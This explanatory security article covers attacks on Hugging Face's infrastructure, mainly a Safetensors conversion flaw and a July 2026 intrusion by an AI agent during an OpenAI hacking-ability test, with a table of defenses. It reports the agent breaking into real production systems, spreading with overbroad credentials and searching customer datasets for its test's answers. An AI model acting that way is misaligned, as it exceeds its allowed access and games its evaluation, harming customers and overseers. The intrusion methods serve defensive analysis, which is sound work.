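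Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service opened pickle files without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code in the service's container. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that the container also held the access token for the service's official bot. The researchers ran code there and contacted an outside server, but did not take the token. An attacker who took it could have proposed changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name.

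An attacker might also have been able to alter every model that later users converted on the real service. HiddenLayer built an imitation of the service and found that changes made by one user's code were still there after a page refresh. If a user converted a private model, the attacker could also have stolen that user's token.

Owners still had to accept the bot's proposals, but they had good reason to trust it. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had both accepted some of them. For one image model with over 3.8 million downloads in a month, Google had accepted a change from the bot and rejected someone else's edit to the model's description. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that model.

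The new format would not have protected the owner from backdoored weights. An owner who doubts a past conversion can repeat it on an isolated machine and compare the two sets of weights, which should match if only the format changed.

Hugging Face could have known about the risk 11 months before HiddenLayer's report, when Trail of Bits (2023), in its audit of Safetensors, listed the conversion tool as vulnerable to code execution. The tool warned people who ran it by hand, but the web service ran it without showing a warning. HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the attack before publishing it, so that Hugging Face could shut the service down or add safeguards.

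### The intrusion of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to enter part of the company's production systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21 that the intruder was an AI agent running on OpenAI's models during an internal test of hacking ability.

The incident involved a dataset repository rather than a poisoned model. Dataset repositories, like model repositories, contain settings that tell software how to load their files. Hugging Face's workers, the programs that process uploads, followed those settings automatically on machines that held internal passwords. A malicious model can exploit the same arrangement, as Wiz had shown with a pickle file.

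Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of two ways the agent got in. In the first, a dataset made the loader read files from the worker's disk. The agent obtained passwords, tokens and the worker's source code this way without running any code. The loader checked only remote addresses against its list of permitted ones, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In the second, a settings field that should have held a number contained a template in Jinja2, the language also used for chat templates. The worker executed the template, which let the agent run its own code.

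| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | First recorded action, at 02:28; the agent gained its first foothold |
| 11 | The busiest day, when the agent was extending its access |
| 13 | Last recorded action, at 14:14 |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 27 | Hugging Face published a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions |

Hugging Face's reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), includes the agent's preparations on another company's servers, so the agent was inside Hugging Face for only part of the period covered.

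Once inside, the agent mostly used valid credentials that had too many permissions, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). An account meant for storage software could create containers anywhere in the cluster. The agent used it to take over one server and spread to eleven. It then found a credential that several clusters shared, and within one second it had full control of two of them. It also obtained a token that allowed changes to the company's source code.

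The agent used credentials from the metadata service to get into the cluster as well, much as Wiz had done two years earlier. The 2024 fix may still have been working, because blocking a server's containers from the metadata service no longer helps once an attacker controls the whole server.

### What the agent reached, and whether it changed any models

Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agent accessed the contents of only five customer datasets. Their names and files suggested that they were related to the test the agent was taking, and Hugging Face believes the agent was looking for the answers. The agent also read internal datasets, several of the company's credentials, and records of searches on the dataset server.

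Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had altered public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, Hugging Face reviewed the access log of the dataset server's database for the whole intrusion and found no changes made from the affected servers.

These findings are credible partly because an agent looking for test answers had little reason to poison a model, but they do not show that it was unable to. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar distinction about packages, noting that someone may have had write access even if there was no unauthorized release.

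HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) adds some independent evidence from 510 files that the researchers recovered from two public repositories where the agent had stored tools and stolen data. The files include signs of a change to a container image, whose purpose the researchers could not determine. This is hard to weigh without knowing which image it was. It could be one that never reached customers, which would fit Hugging Face's finding.

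Users who recorded a model's file fingerprints before July 9 can check them against the current files without relying on Hugging Face's logs. A developer's signature allows the same check if the signing key was not stored on the hub.

Hugging Face closed both ways in, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the exposed credentials and tightened its rules on which containers may run. The agent had done much of its work over a weekend, and Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

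### Which defenses would have stopped each attack

Three defenses recur in these cases. A hub can isolate each worker from the hub's internal systems and from other customers, issue credentials that expire quickly, and allow processing jobs to change only their own output.

| Case | Isolated workers | Short-lived credentials | No write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's Inference API | Would have stopped it | Little help, because the server supplied fresh ones | No help, because the researchers only had to read secrets |
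| Building applications for Spaces | Would have stopped it, if each customer had separate storage | No help, because the registry apparently required no login | Would have prevented overwriting but not copying |
| Replicate | Would have stopped it, if the model had its own network | No help, because the connection was already open | No help, because the researchers borrowed director's access |
| Safetensors conversion | Would have protected later users, if each job had a new container | Would have limited how long a thief could use the bot's token | Would have stopped false proposals, if a separate program had held the token |
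| July 2026 intrusion | Would probably have confined the agent to one worker with nothing valuable on it | Would have limited later misuse, but probably not the intrusion | Would have blocked some steps, if it had covered every account within the agent's reach |

Isolation helps most, but a container alone does not isolate the worker enough. A well-isolated worker runs in its own virtual machine, holds no passwords, cannot reach the metadata service or the internal network, and is deleted when the job ends. Keeping passwords off the worker matters as much as the barrier around it. The agent's first way into Hugging Face in 2026 only let it read local files, so a stronger barrier would not have protected the worker's secrets.

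The worker also needs a safe way to deliver its results. In the conversion service, the worker could have saved the new file and stopped. A separate program that never opened the pickle file could then have checked that the new file was valid Safetensors and sent the proposal to the right repository. A malicious model could still have produced bad weights, but only for its own repository.

Short-lived credentials are less useful against a fast attacker. Delinea reports that the agent logged in to the dataset server's database six minutes after taking control of a server, using a password that never expired. A password that lasted an hour would probably have worked just as well. Expiry dates still limit the damage afterwards. The agent left a temporary Amazon cloud credential in a public repository, where anyone could have used it for another three or four hours. It also left a database password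 there, which would work until somebody replaced it.

Customers cannot inspect a hub's internal barriers, but they can limit what a break-in would expose by restricting each access token to the repositories it needs and keeping their most sensitive models and prompts on their own servers. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face advised all users to replace their tokens and review recent account activity.
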